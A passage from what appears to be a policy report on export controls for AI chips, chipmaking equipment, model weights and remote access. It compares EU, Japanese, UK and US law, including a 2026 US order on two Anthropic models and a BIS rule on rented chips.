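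These orders control exports only. When the Dutch government intervened in the management of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, it used a separate emergency law.

### The patchwork in 2026

In October 2024, National Law Review's *EU Member States Implement Additional Measures to Regulate Export* counted 15 member states with extra controls under Article 9. The Commission's note of May 2026 lists 19. Nine of those 19 described controls on particular goods, but about half reported only that their governments may restrict unlisted items, so the newer figure overstates how much member states control.

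Those nine use very different controls. Germany defines its entries by detailed technical parameters, as the United States does. In July 2024 it added equipment for etching and inspecting chips, to align with American controls. Lithuania instead lists goods by customs code and bans them from leaving the EU through its road border crossings. Its long list includes computers, integrated circuits and chipmaking machines, but also ball bearings and smartphones. A border guard can apply such a list without checking technical parameters, but it also stops a lot of harmless trade. Italy's list covers only small aircraft engines and their parts, and only for four countries.

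Some states also have powers that resemble the American letter more closely than Article 4 does. Section 6 of Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the government restrict an individual transaction to avert a danger to the country's essential security interests or foreign relations. Finland can require a licence for any unlisted item that may be intended for a use that significantly endangers public or national security. Neither provision requires a link to weapons of mass destruction or an arms embargo, so either could in principle cover a shipment of AI chips to a civilian buyer.

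Finland has also put AI chips on its national list. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) reports that the Commission's July 2026 compilation contains the lists of Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. Spain's list includes chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, the Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment, and Finland's covers high-performance chips such as graphics processors (GPUs), along with related computers and technology.

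Finland is not a major producer of AI chips, but its entry could matter in other member states. Because the Commission has published it, any of them can now use Article 10 to require a licence from, for example, a server dealer that wants to re-export Nvidia chips. The state would not have to draft its own definition of an AI chip, but its authority would have to find a possible threat to public security and inform the dealer, and it might not learn of the sale in time.

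The July compilation omits the German and French lists, so it is less clear whether other states can rely on them. The May note prints the German entries in full, which may be enough because the Commission published the note under the same article. The note identifies the French controls on quantum computers and chip equipment only by the dates of the ministerial orders, so exporters outside France would have to look up the French text to find out what the controls cover.

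### Bringing blocked items into the common list

Many of these national controls were a response to deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can veto any addition to the control list. The European Commission complained in a paper quoted by CSIS that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies. In 2025 the EU put some of the blocked items on its own common list.

The EU's member states unanimously endorsed new control commitments on 23 May 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items*. The Commission adopted a delegated act on 8 September and, after the two-month objection period, published the new list on 14 November. It took effect the next day. ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the update combined decisions the international groups had taken in 2024 with items that those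 groups could not agree on but the EU's members had endorsed. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* notes that this was the first update to include items the groups had not agreed on, which have their own "500" series of entries.

The update covered quantum computers, the cryogenic electronics they need, and equipment for depositing thin layers of material on chips. Several states already had national controls on similar items. Finland reported in May 2026 that the common list had replaced everything on its national list except the entries on high-performance chips and related computers and technology.

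It is debatable whether the regulation allows this. The Commission may amend Annex I to reflect commitments that states "have accepted as members of" the international groups. This most naturally means controls that the group itself has adopted. The Commission's approach seems to require a looser reading, in which member states can accept a commitment even though Russia stopped the group from adopting it. That reading stretches the law less than BIS did in 2022, when it treated chip factories as possible support for weapons of mass destruction, but an exporter with enough at stake could challenge it.

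The method still requires consensus, though among 27 governments rather than Wassenaar's members. That is easier to reach without Russia, but it gives a reluctant state considerable influence. The process was also slow, with the update taking effect 176 days after the member states had endorsed it, about as long as the first Dutch rule took from announcement to effect.

### Japan

Japan controls exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 requires licences for exports of specified goods, and Article 25 does the same for technology. The current system dates largely from 1987, when Japan tightened the act after American intelligence found that the Toshiba Machine Company had breached CoCom rules by supplying the Soviet Union with milling machines for its submarine programme.

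Under the act, the government sets the list of goods and can add items without going back to parliament. Most entries come from the international groups, but Article 48 allows Japan to act alone if it considers that an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security". Japan has had little trouble using this broad power for commercial technology, and it tightened controls on exports of certain chemicals to South Korea in 2019.

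On 31 March 2023 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that it would control 23 types of chipmaking equipment. It invited public comments on a draft, issued the final ordinance on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July. This took 114 days, about two months less than in the Netherlands, even though it included a consultation. However, the consultation meant that Chinese buyers could read what Japan planned to restrict and order it before the controls took effect, which BIS had tried to prevent in 2022.

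Like the Dutch, Japanese ministers insisted that the rule was not aimed at any one country. Reuters reported in July 2023 that officials would not start from a presumption of denial, which potentially made Japan's requirement much milder than the American one, even for identical machines. China still bought about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024. Much of that was probably older equipment that the controls did not cover, so the figure does not show that the controls failed. Japan would put this trade at risk if it went further.

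Japan has still continued to add controls. In September 2024 it restricted exports of technology for an advanced transistor design and of certain scanning electron microscopes, which can image the circuits inside a chip. In January 2025 METI proposed controlling 21 more items and added 42 organisations to its end-user list. China's Commerce Ministry responded that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

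### The United Kingdom

The Export Control Act 2002 lets British ministers set export controls by making rules under it, known as secondary legislation. The main set of rules is the Export Control Order 2008. To add an item, the government lays an amendment to the Order before Parliament. The amendment becomes law without a vote unless either House rejects it, which very rarely happens.

By convention, the government waits at least 21 days between laying such an instrument and bringing it into force. This is not a legal requirement, and a department can act sooner in an urgent case if it explains why. Even the normal delay is shorter than in the EU or Japan.

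The act lets ministers impose lasting controls only for certain purposes, which include preventing terrorism, breaches of human rights and harm to the security of the UK or other countries. For other purposes, ministers can make a temporary order, which must expire within twelve months. ECRA has no such time limit. A British government could use a temporary order to restrict a new technology before it had worked out which of the purposes for lasting controls applied.

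In 2024, the UK used its ordinary procedure to add controls on emerging technologies. It laid the amending regulations before Parliament in March and brought them into force on 1 April. They covered quantum computers, cryogenic equipment, some semiconductor technology and additive manufacturing, much like the national lists that France, Spain and other countries adopted around the same time. Since leaving the EU, the UK has not needed to notify the Commission or consider free movement between Great Britain and the continent. Northern Ireland still follows the EU regulation under the post-Brexit arrangements.

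British officials can also tell an individual exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect a weapons or military use. In May 2022 the government added China to the destinations covered by the military control, which removed doubt about whether the control applied there. That doubt remains for the military control in Article 4 of the EU regulation.

The following table compares the main European and Japanese rules by the time between the first official announcement or agreement and legal effect.

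| Control | Announced or agreed | Took effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first equipment rule | 8 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | 177 days |
| Japan, 23 types of equipment | 31 March 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 114 days |
| UK, emerging technologies | March 2024 | 1 April 2024 | about 3 weeks |
| Netherlands, more DUV machines | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | 1 day |
| Netherlands, measuring equipment and software | 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | 76 days |
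| EU, 2025 update of the common list | 23 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 | 176 days |

### Power, capacity and will

According to CSIS, an effective export control requires authority, capacity and will. It found that American allies mostly have the authority to list chips and chipmaking equipment but lack most of the wider American tools, including a strong equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad. EU governments have no end-user lists, so to target a particular company they have to use sanctions, which need the agreement of all 27 member states.

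Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, described the resulting gaps to a Senate committee in February 2023. Under the deal the United States had reportedly reached with the Netherlands and Japan, Dutch and Japanese engineers could still help advanced Chinese factories, as long as they did not supply a controlled item. Neither country would add controls like those of the Entity List or restrict unlisted parts that China could use to build its own chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore keep selling goods and services that their American competitors could not.

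CSIS recommends that allies use their existing powers to stop their citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China. This would be difficult in the EU because the regulation controls technical assistance only for the three uses in Article 4. A member state would have to find a separate basis in national law or adopt the American argument that advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction. CSIS reports that the allies do not accept this argument.

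The allies probably have more power to target individual countries than CSIS suggests. CSIS lists country-specific restrictions among the tools that allies generally lack, and German officials told its researchers that targeting a country requires sanctions. But the EU regulation expressly allows national controls on exports to "all or certain destinations", and governments have used this power. Germany's own list restricts certain trucks only when they are bound for North Korea or Iran, and its newer entries on chip equipment exempt the EU and a group of close partners. A member state could apparently write a list entry for China alone, so the country-neutral wording of the chip controls looks more like a diplomatic choice than a legal requirement.

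This supports CSIS's argument that political will matters as much as legal authority. Article 9 already applied when the United States issued its chip controls on 7 October 2022. The Netherlands announced 152 days later that it would follow, and its rule took effect 177 days after that. Better drafting of EU law would not have shortened either period. Germany had similar powers in March 2024, when American officials reportedly asked it to stop shipments of Zeiss optical components to China, but it was reluctant to act.

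Governments had understandable reasons to hesitate. CSIS reports that former American officials have said allies did not really understand why the United States wanted the China-specific controls or how the controls served common security. Allies also expected China to retaliate. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, warned in a newspaper interview that the Dutch restrictions would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this".

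Capacity is the third requirement. Even a willing government needs engineers to assess applications and investigators to find evasion, and CSIS notes that the United States spends considerably more on this than its allies do. A small country could quickly adopt all the US rules and still gain little if it lacked the staff to enforce them.

### National action or a common approach

National controls are the EU's fastest option, but there are serious arguments against relying on them, two of which are in the regulation's preamble. Differing rules distort competition, because companies in strict countries lose sales to those in lenient ones. Free movement of dual-use goods inside the EU also depends on a common system of control. If every state has its own list, each has a reason to start checking what its neighbours might re-export.

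A third argument for acting together is that China would harm itself more by retaliating against all 27 member states than against one. The ambassador's warning to the Dutch showed that China can put heavy pressure on a country that acts alone. Smaller members would also gain some say over decisions that affect their companies, which they lack when the Dutch government agrees on a rule with the United States.

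For these reasons, the Commission has wanted a larger role, but it concedes that the EU "does not have the necessary legal provisions" for uniform controls of its own. In January 2024 it proposed better coordination of national controls as part of a wider economic security package. CSIS found that existing coordination suffers from inconsistent national laws and too little consultation between states.

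The arguments for a common approach are strongest for goods that firms in several member states make, such as deposition tools or quantum equipment. They are weaker for advanced lithography, since no other European company can take over ASML's sales. Waiting for 27 governments to agree to control an ASML machine would have given Chinese customers more time to buy it, though it might also have protected the Netherlands from Chinese retaliation.

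The 2025 update suggests that the two approaches can work in sequence. The Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Finland controlled items nationally first, and the EU later added many of them to the common list. The weak point is the period in between, when other states can help only through case-by-case notices under Article 10. EU legislators could shorten this period by extending the regulation's urgent procedure to new items on Annex I. The Commission could then list an item as soon as member states endorsed it, and Parliament and the Council would keep their right to object. In 2025 this would have saved the 68 days between the Commission's decision and its legal effect, but not the 108 days the Commission took to adopt the act after the governments had agreed.

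## Controls on know-how, model weights and remote use

Export control law developed around physical goods. When a lithography machine is shipped abroad to a known address, officials can check the paperwork, hold the shipment and visit the buyer later. Know-how and model weights are harder to track, because an engineer can explain a manufacturing process over the phone, and a thief can copy weights without removing the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. Remote access fits the law worst, because the customer uses a chip or a model that never moves. In 2026 the US government tried to control remote access in two ways. In June the Commerce Department treated the use of a model as an export, and in November BIS made the export of chips depend on who would rent them. The November approach has the firmer legal basis, though parts of it are doubtful too.

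### What counts as exporting knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" in the EAR to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a file abroad counts as much as shipping a machine. The EAR distinguish between technology, source code and object code. Technology is information necessary to develop, make or use an item, such as the settings for each step in a chip factory. Source code is a program as a programmer writes and reads it. Object code is the version a computer runs, which people can hardly read.

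A company releases technology or source code when it reveals the contents to a foreign person. East Tennessee State University's *Deemed Exports* page lists everyday examples, including laboratory tours, phone calls, shared computer files and visual inspection. A release inside the United States is a deemed export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A California toolmaker that teaches a controlled process to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa has therefore exported it to China. If the engineer has since become a Canadian citizen, the destination is Canada. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the company can teach them freely.

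The deemed export rule applies as soon as BIS lists a technology, so it adds no further legal delay. BIS can also exempt a technology from the rule, as BIS generally did for new controls under President Biden.

Two exclusions matter for AI. The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, so the law does not assume that a foreign employee who runs a program has learned how it works. The EAR also do not apply to published technology and software, meaning material that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order suggests that Anthropic could have used this second exclusion because so many people already used Fable 5. But the essay's main argument is that letting people use a model does not release it. If that is right, it is hard to see how public use could have published Fable 5, since Anthropic never gave the public a copy.

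The classification of model weights is less clear. Weights are numbers that a computer runs and no person can read, so they resemble object code, but they also contain nearly everything the developer paid to learn. Both the essay and Rozenshtein treat them as technology. The AI Diffusion Rule also listed them in the technology part of the control list, under entry 4E091, which BIS deleted in November 2026. If a court now decided that weights were object code, a foreign employee in San Francisco could copy them without causing a deemed export, although sending them abroad would still be an export.

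The deletion also means that no entry on the list names the weights of general-purpose models. A developer that wants to send its weights to a foreign data centre normally needs a licence only if an end-use or end-user control applies, or if BIS has told it by letter that it needs one.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce's June order to Anthropic required licences for "sending or taking" the two models out of the country and for releasing them to foreign persons. The essay in Harvard Law Review argues that neither happens when a person types a prompt and reads the reply. The model stays on the provider's servers, and the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and that even seeing an item briefly may not count as a release.

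The essay also relies on the exclusion of object code. If a company can give a foreign employee an entire working program without that counting as a release, then letting someone send questions to a program on a remote server should be even less likely to count as one. This argument covers only foreign users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For users abroad, the essay has to rely on the simpler point that the provider sends them no part of the model. BIS had taken the same view of cloud computing. In guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it said that providing computational capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user.

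Commerce would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities this way, so Commerce could cite the company's own evidence. The essay answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the EAR do not count transferring object code to a foreign employee as a release.

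That comparison is fair as a matter of legal drafting, but it understates the practical problem. Distillation can transfer much of a model's capability without copying its weights, and the EAR have no category for capability. But distillation requires many queries, so a control aimed at it would limit how many each customer could make. It would rarely need to stop a programmer in Toronto from asking for help with one bug.

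Rozenshtein has suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be technology, if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the question of whether the user receives the model. Suppose a foreign user asks for help with a listed chipmaking tool, and the model works out a design step that nobody has published. The provider would then have sent controlled information abroad, just as if an employee had emailed it.

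The essay raises two objections to using this theory to defend the June order. The order named the models but did not mention individual answers, and it did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help to develop. The theory could support a narrower order, such as one requiring a licence for answers about a particular manufacturing process. Such an order would be hard to follow, because the provider would have to judge millions of answers one at a time, and an answer that only repeats published material is outside the EAR.

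The essay adds that future answers do not exist yet, so access to them is only potential. Commerce has a good reply, which is that licence requirements are meant to prevent things that have not happened yet. Officials control a machine's export before it reaches a weapons plant. ECRA also lets Commerce take other necessary action that no law prohibits. But prevention only justifies acting early against an export, and Commerce would still have to show that what it wants to prevent is an export. A dangerous answer that contains no controlled technology might justify another law without being an export under ECRA.

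Three days after the order, Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. The argument against treating access as an export seems stronger on the existing text, particularly because BIS had said for years that its rules did not cover computing services. American sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services, so the law can restrict remote use when legislators and officials provide for it. But those sanctions rest on IEEPA, which has its own exception for informational materials and no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

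### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the Senate, would settle much of this dispute by adding remote access to ECRA. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, from a location other than the item's. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

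The bill would add remote access throughout the statute, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The President could control remote access, and Commerce could require licences for it, including by notifying a single company under paragraph 15 of section 4813(a) that it needs one. The statute's civil and criminal penalties would also apply. Since ECRA exempts these functions from ordinary rulemaking procedure, BIS could control remote use as quickly as it now controls shipments.

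American Action Forum describes the bill as a way to close gaps in controls on rented computing power. The bill's wording goes further, because items under ECRA include software and technology as well as chips. It would therefore probably cover remote access to a hosted model, and access by a foreign employee in California to a server in Virginia. If the bill had been law in June, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to seek licences without arguing that a reply to a prompt was an export. Commerce would still have needed a better basis for the order than section 4817, which the bill does not amend.

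The bill puts few limits on this power. It does not define which risks are serious or require the Secretary to publish the determination. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", which could expose a cloud company to civil penalties for careless customer checks, though it keeps the existing standard of intent for crimes. Commerce would have to keep one House and one Senate committee informed of planned rules, including the risk, the method and the likely economic effects, but the committees could not veto the rules.

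The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, 280 days after its introduction, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*). Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the same committee (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*). In July, American Action Forum reported that some lawmakers wanted to put parts of the Act and three related bills into the annual defence bill. The Act was still not law in mid-November, and if the Senate does not act before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

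### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but on 15 November 2026 it announced an interim final rule on remote access anyway. The rule took effect on publication on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual credit as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

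The rule addresses a difference in how export controls treated buying and renting advanced chips. Earlier in the year, BIS had confirmed in guidance that companies headquartered in China need a licence to receive these chips anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to install its own Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Chinese companies had been renting chips this way in several places, including parts of Southeast Asia.

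Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides or will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that it includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others. The table lists this control alongside the rule's other destinations and the existing control on direct sales.

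| Recipient of advanced chips | When an exporter needs a licence | How BIS treats applications |
|---|---|---|
| Company from Macau or a D:5 country, wherever it operates | Any shipment | Mostly presumption of denial; case by case for some weaker chips for China and Macau |
| Data centre anywhere that serves such companies | If it provides them with more than 12 million TPP | Case by case |
| Anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Any shipment, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the supplier reports monthly | Case by case |
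| Anyone in the United Arab Emirates | Most shipments, unless the US has pre-approved the consignee and all end users | Presumption of approval |

A Chinese company thus has a better chance of renting powerful chips than of buying them. This makes sense if officials think they can cut off a renter's access later, which they cannot do once a company owns the chips. But BIS has not said what factors will decide a case-by-case review.

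#### Working out the threshold

The limit applies to total TPP, added up over all the advanced chips that a data centre makes available to these companies. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100 chips.

With the older A100, which has a TPP of 4,992, it is about 2,400 chips.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a low-volume order. Whether it is too low depends on what a tenant could do with 760 chips. A tenant could adapt an existing model or run one for many customers, but could not, in any useful time, train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level above which the Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. At their theoretical peak on 8-bit numbers, the chips together perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they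 would need more than two years, and real training runs are slower.

BIS counts the capacity at each data centre, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten separate owners. To prevent this, the rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A company that connected its ten rentals to train one large model would probably exceed the limit. It might stay within the limit if it used each site separately to answer customers' prompts, which needs much less communication between sites.

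#### Customer checks

The new control depends on what the exporter knows, and a chip seller usually knows little about its customers' customers. BIS therefore expects the exporter to obtain records of the data centre's own checks, including whether any tenant is directly or indirectly owned or controlled from Macau or a D:5 country. Law firms disagree about what happens if the data centre cannot or will not supply these records. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review (2026) describes the missing records as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

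According to Holland & Knight, the control also covers a tenant from outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A European AI developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and sells a Chinese retailer access to its model could create a licence problem for the data centre's supplier. The control therefore lets BIS regulate some remote use of models without having to call that use an export.

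The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the exporter files a report. It says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. However, the same chips can run both kinds of system, and a report filed before delivery cannot show what a tenant will run on them a year later.

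#### Chips already installed

The rule also applies to hardware that left the United States long ago. If a data centre starts providing more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer within the country. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original import and even if an American company runs the site. Exporters must warn recipients about this. BIS gave shipments already on their way when the rule came out 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

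Data centres that were already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The companies renting computing power cannot stockpile it during that time, but they can train models and keep them.

This 90-day clause is the weakest part of the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift. If the service began before the rule and has not changed, there has been no new shipment or change of use, so it is hard to see what in ECRA the data centre would be violating. BIS relies on a threat to withhold future chips, which may well be enough, since few operators can do without Nvidia. The Legal 500 notes that it is also unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days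 end.

In the rule, BIS also says that an older control on chips exported "for an entity" from these countries had always covered cases where the entity was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such statements contestable. BIS could say that its cloud guidance concerned only the service, not the export of the chips behind it, but a company that had read the guidance had little reason to make that distinction.

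The rest of the rule is easier to defend. When an exporter ships new chips to a data centre that will serve a Chinese tenant, the chips cross a border and BIS imposes a condition on their use, as it has long done with other goods. BIS calls this a "logical extension" of existing controls, which is fair for new shipments but somewhat harder to justify when an existing site changes use. Because the rule relies on hardware being exported, it does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case.

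#### The added countries

In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the licence requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server trade gives some support for including Malaysia. BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators when reviewing applications, so governments can improve their companies' chances of getting a licence.

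The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Under the rule, any country that tolerates evasion risks import restrictions and a lower status under American export rules, and the people involved risk being placed on the Entity List. According to the Legal 500, exporters now need a licence for about 45 countries, whoever the end user is.

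The United Arab Emirates is among the places that need licences, but it gets them on much better terms, which BIS had set in July 2026. Those terms do not exempt it from the data-centre control, so an Emirati operator on the approved list still needs a licence to give Chinese tenants more than 12 million TPP.

BIS also tightened its January 2025 rule requiring chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled. Factories now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is in China, one of the five added countries or various others. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, which cannot qualify as "authorized" and need separate approval.

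### Controls on what Americans do

BIS can also control know-how by regulating the people who have it. In October 2022 it required US persons, meaning mainly American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. The requirement took effect five days after its release. Officials have to prove only that a US person provided support, not that controlled information changed hands.

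ECRA does not list chipmaking among the activities it regulates, so BIS controlled it by linking it to weapons of mass destruction. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), BIS reasoned that advanced chips go into supercomputers and weapon systems, which China is using to modernise its armed forces, and that this modernisation includes weapons of mass destruction.

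Each step is possible, and nuclear weapons designers do use supercomputers. But similar reasoning would cover work on power stations, software or almost anything else a modern army needs. When Congress extended the list of regulated work in December 2022, two months after the rule, it did not add chipmaking.

BIS narrowed the first rule a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it wanted to avoid unduly undermining Americans' ability to work for companies based in the United States and closely allied countries. The change spared firms such as ASML from having to keep their American staff away from Chinese customers. It also leaves much of that work for allied governments to regulate, most of which lack a comparable control on services.

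The rule concerns chipmaking, so an American researcher does not need a licence under it to do research at a civilian AI laboratory in Beijing. The researcher is not allowed to take controlled technology there, but most methods for training AI models are not on the control list.

### What stays out of reach

These laws have little effect on published models. Once the weights are public, they are outside the EAR, and anyone can run a copy without the developer's knowledge. If BIS told an American developer that it needed a licence to send its weights to one company in Shanghai, the developer might still be able to publish them for everyone, including that company. Whether the government could forbid publication is a constitutional question.

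American law has even less power over foreign developers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results of British and American government tests of its hacking ability. On a test of 41 recent flaws in a widely used browser engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice, which the best closed models managed for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

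The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects the most those models can do, not what the public can use. An attacker who cannot get past those safeguards may find the weaker open model more useful. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A licence order for a closed model can still give defenders some extra months, but Graylin and Rosenwasser are probably right that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI altogether.

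Know-how can also leave through hiring, and the deemed export rule covers only part of this. An American company may need a licence to teach a foreign engineer a controlled process. If BIS grants it, the law already treats the engineer's home country as the destination, so there is little left to control when the engineer goes home. Many of the most useful things people learn at a chipmaker or an AI laboratory, such as a feel for which experiments will fail or the knowledge that a certain approach works at all, are also not technology in the legal sense. An engineer can take this knowledge to a new employer without copying a file. Even where the knowledge is on the control list, investigators would have to prove what somebody said in a meeting abroad.

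The US-persons rule avoids that problem of proof, but it covers only Americans. It does not stop a Dutch or Taiwanese engineer with the same skills and experience from taking the job in China. Extending such a control to everyone who has worked on a bottleneck technology in the United States would make the country less attractive to the foreign researchers its AI companies depend on.

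## Controls that reach goods made abroad

An export control normally covers goods that leave the country imposing it, so a company that can make the same product abroad can keep supplying the customer from there. A government can respond by persuading the other country to adopt a matching control or by claiming authority over the foreign-made goods. The United States has claimed this authority for decades and widened it sharply in 2020, 2022 and 2024. China announced similar rules in October 2025. A month later, the two countries suspended their newest rules of this kind as part of a trade truce.

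### Japan's chip chemicals

Japan's 2019 controls on exports to South Korea show how production can move around a control. The trade ministry, METI, tightened licensing for three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant material. Exporters had been able to cover many shipments with one bulk licence, but now needed an individual licence for each contract. METI announced the change on 1 July and brought it into force on 4 July, according to *Japan*, an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures. Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains* describes the change as a case-by-case review, not a ban.

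Japan said South Korea was not doing enough to prevent the resale of sensitive goods. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information, relayed a newspaper report that hydrogen fluoride licensed for export to South Korea had gone on to China. Many observers instead linked Japan's controls to a dispute between the two governments over wartime forced labour.

Makioka and Zhang (2023), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared how trade in the restricted chemicals changed after July 2019 with how unaffected trade changed over the same period. They also used the synthetic control method, which combines several unaffected series into one that resembles the restricted trade before the control. They found that the controls cut Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 87.9 percent, but found no such fall for the other two chemicals.

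In 2018, South Korea got 88 percent of its photoresist imports from Japan, but only 32 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports, with 63 percent coming from China. So the trade that collapsed was in hydrogen fluoride, which South Korea could also buy elsewhere, while photoresist, for which it depended on Japan, kept arriving. Japanese officials presumably approved the photoresist licences, since refusing them would have stopped Korean chip factories.

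Buyers and sellers both adjusted. South Korea bought more from Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6 percent. Output also rose at Korean firms and at the Korean affiliates of Japanese companies. Makioka and Zhang interpret this as Japanese firms shifting production to South Korea, but the Korean government's 7.8 trillion won programme to reduce dependence on imported materials may also have contributed. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) found in *Firm Responses to Export Controls* that Korean companies able to make the restricted materials expanded their production capacity and sold more, without spending more on research.

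Japan's measure covered related technology as well as the chemicals, so a Japanese company might have needed permission to send a new process to its Korean subsidiary. But a plant that already had the process could make more of the chemicals without permission. By the time Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, South Korea had more capacity to make them itself. A country trying to keep a bottleneck technology from an adversary would face the same problem if its companies had suitable factories abroad.

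### The foreign direct product rule

The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to apply export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology, software or tools. The name refers to a group of rules in section 734.9 of the EAR, each covering certain items going to certain places or companies. A "direct product" is the immediate result of using a technology or program, such as a machine built from American designs. A chip can also qualify if the plant that made it, or an important machine in that plant, is a direct product of American technology.

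BIS first used the foreign direct product rule on a large scale against Huawei in 2020. Huawei was already on the Entity List, but TSMC could still make chips for it in Taiwan because the chips had little American content. The 2020 version of the rule covered them because TSMC used American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2022, BIS wrote similar rules for advanced chips and supercomputers going to China. Without these rules, the chip controls would not have covered many of the chips they were meant to restrict, since factories outside the United States make most advanced AI chips.

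The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the approach to chipmaking equipment. Suppose that a South Korean company designs and builds a machine that lays thin films of metal on silicon wafers, and a memory factory in China orders it. The machine has no American parts, but one of its circuit boards has a controller chip from a foundry in Taiwan. The company would have to work through these steps:

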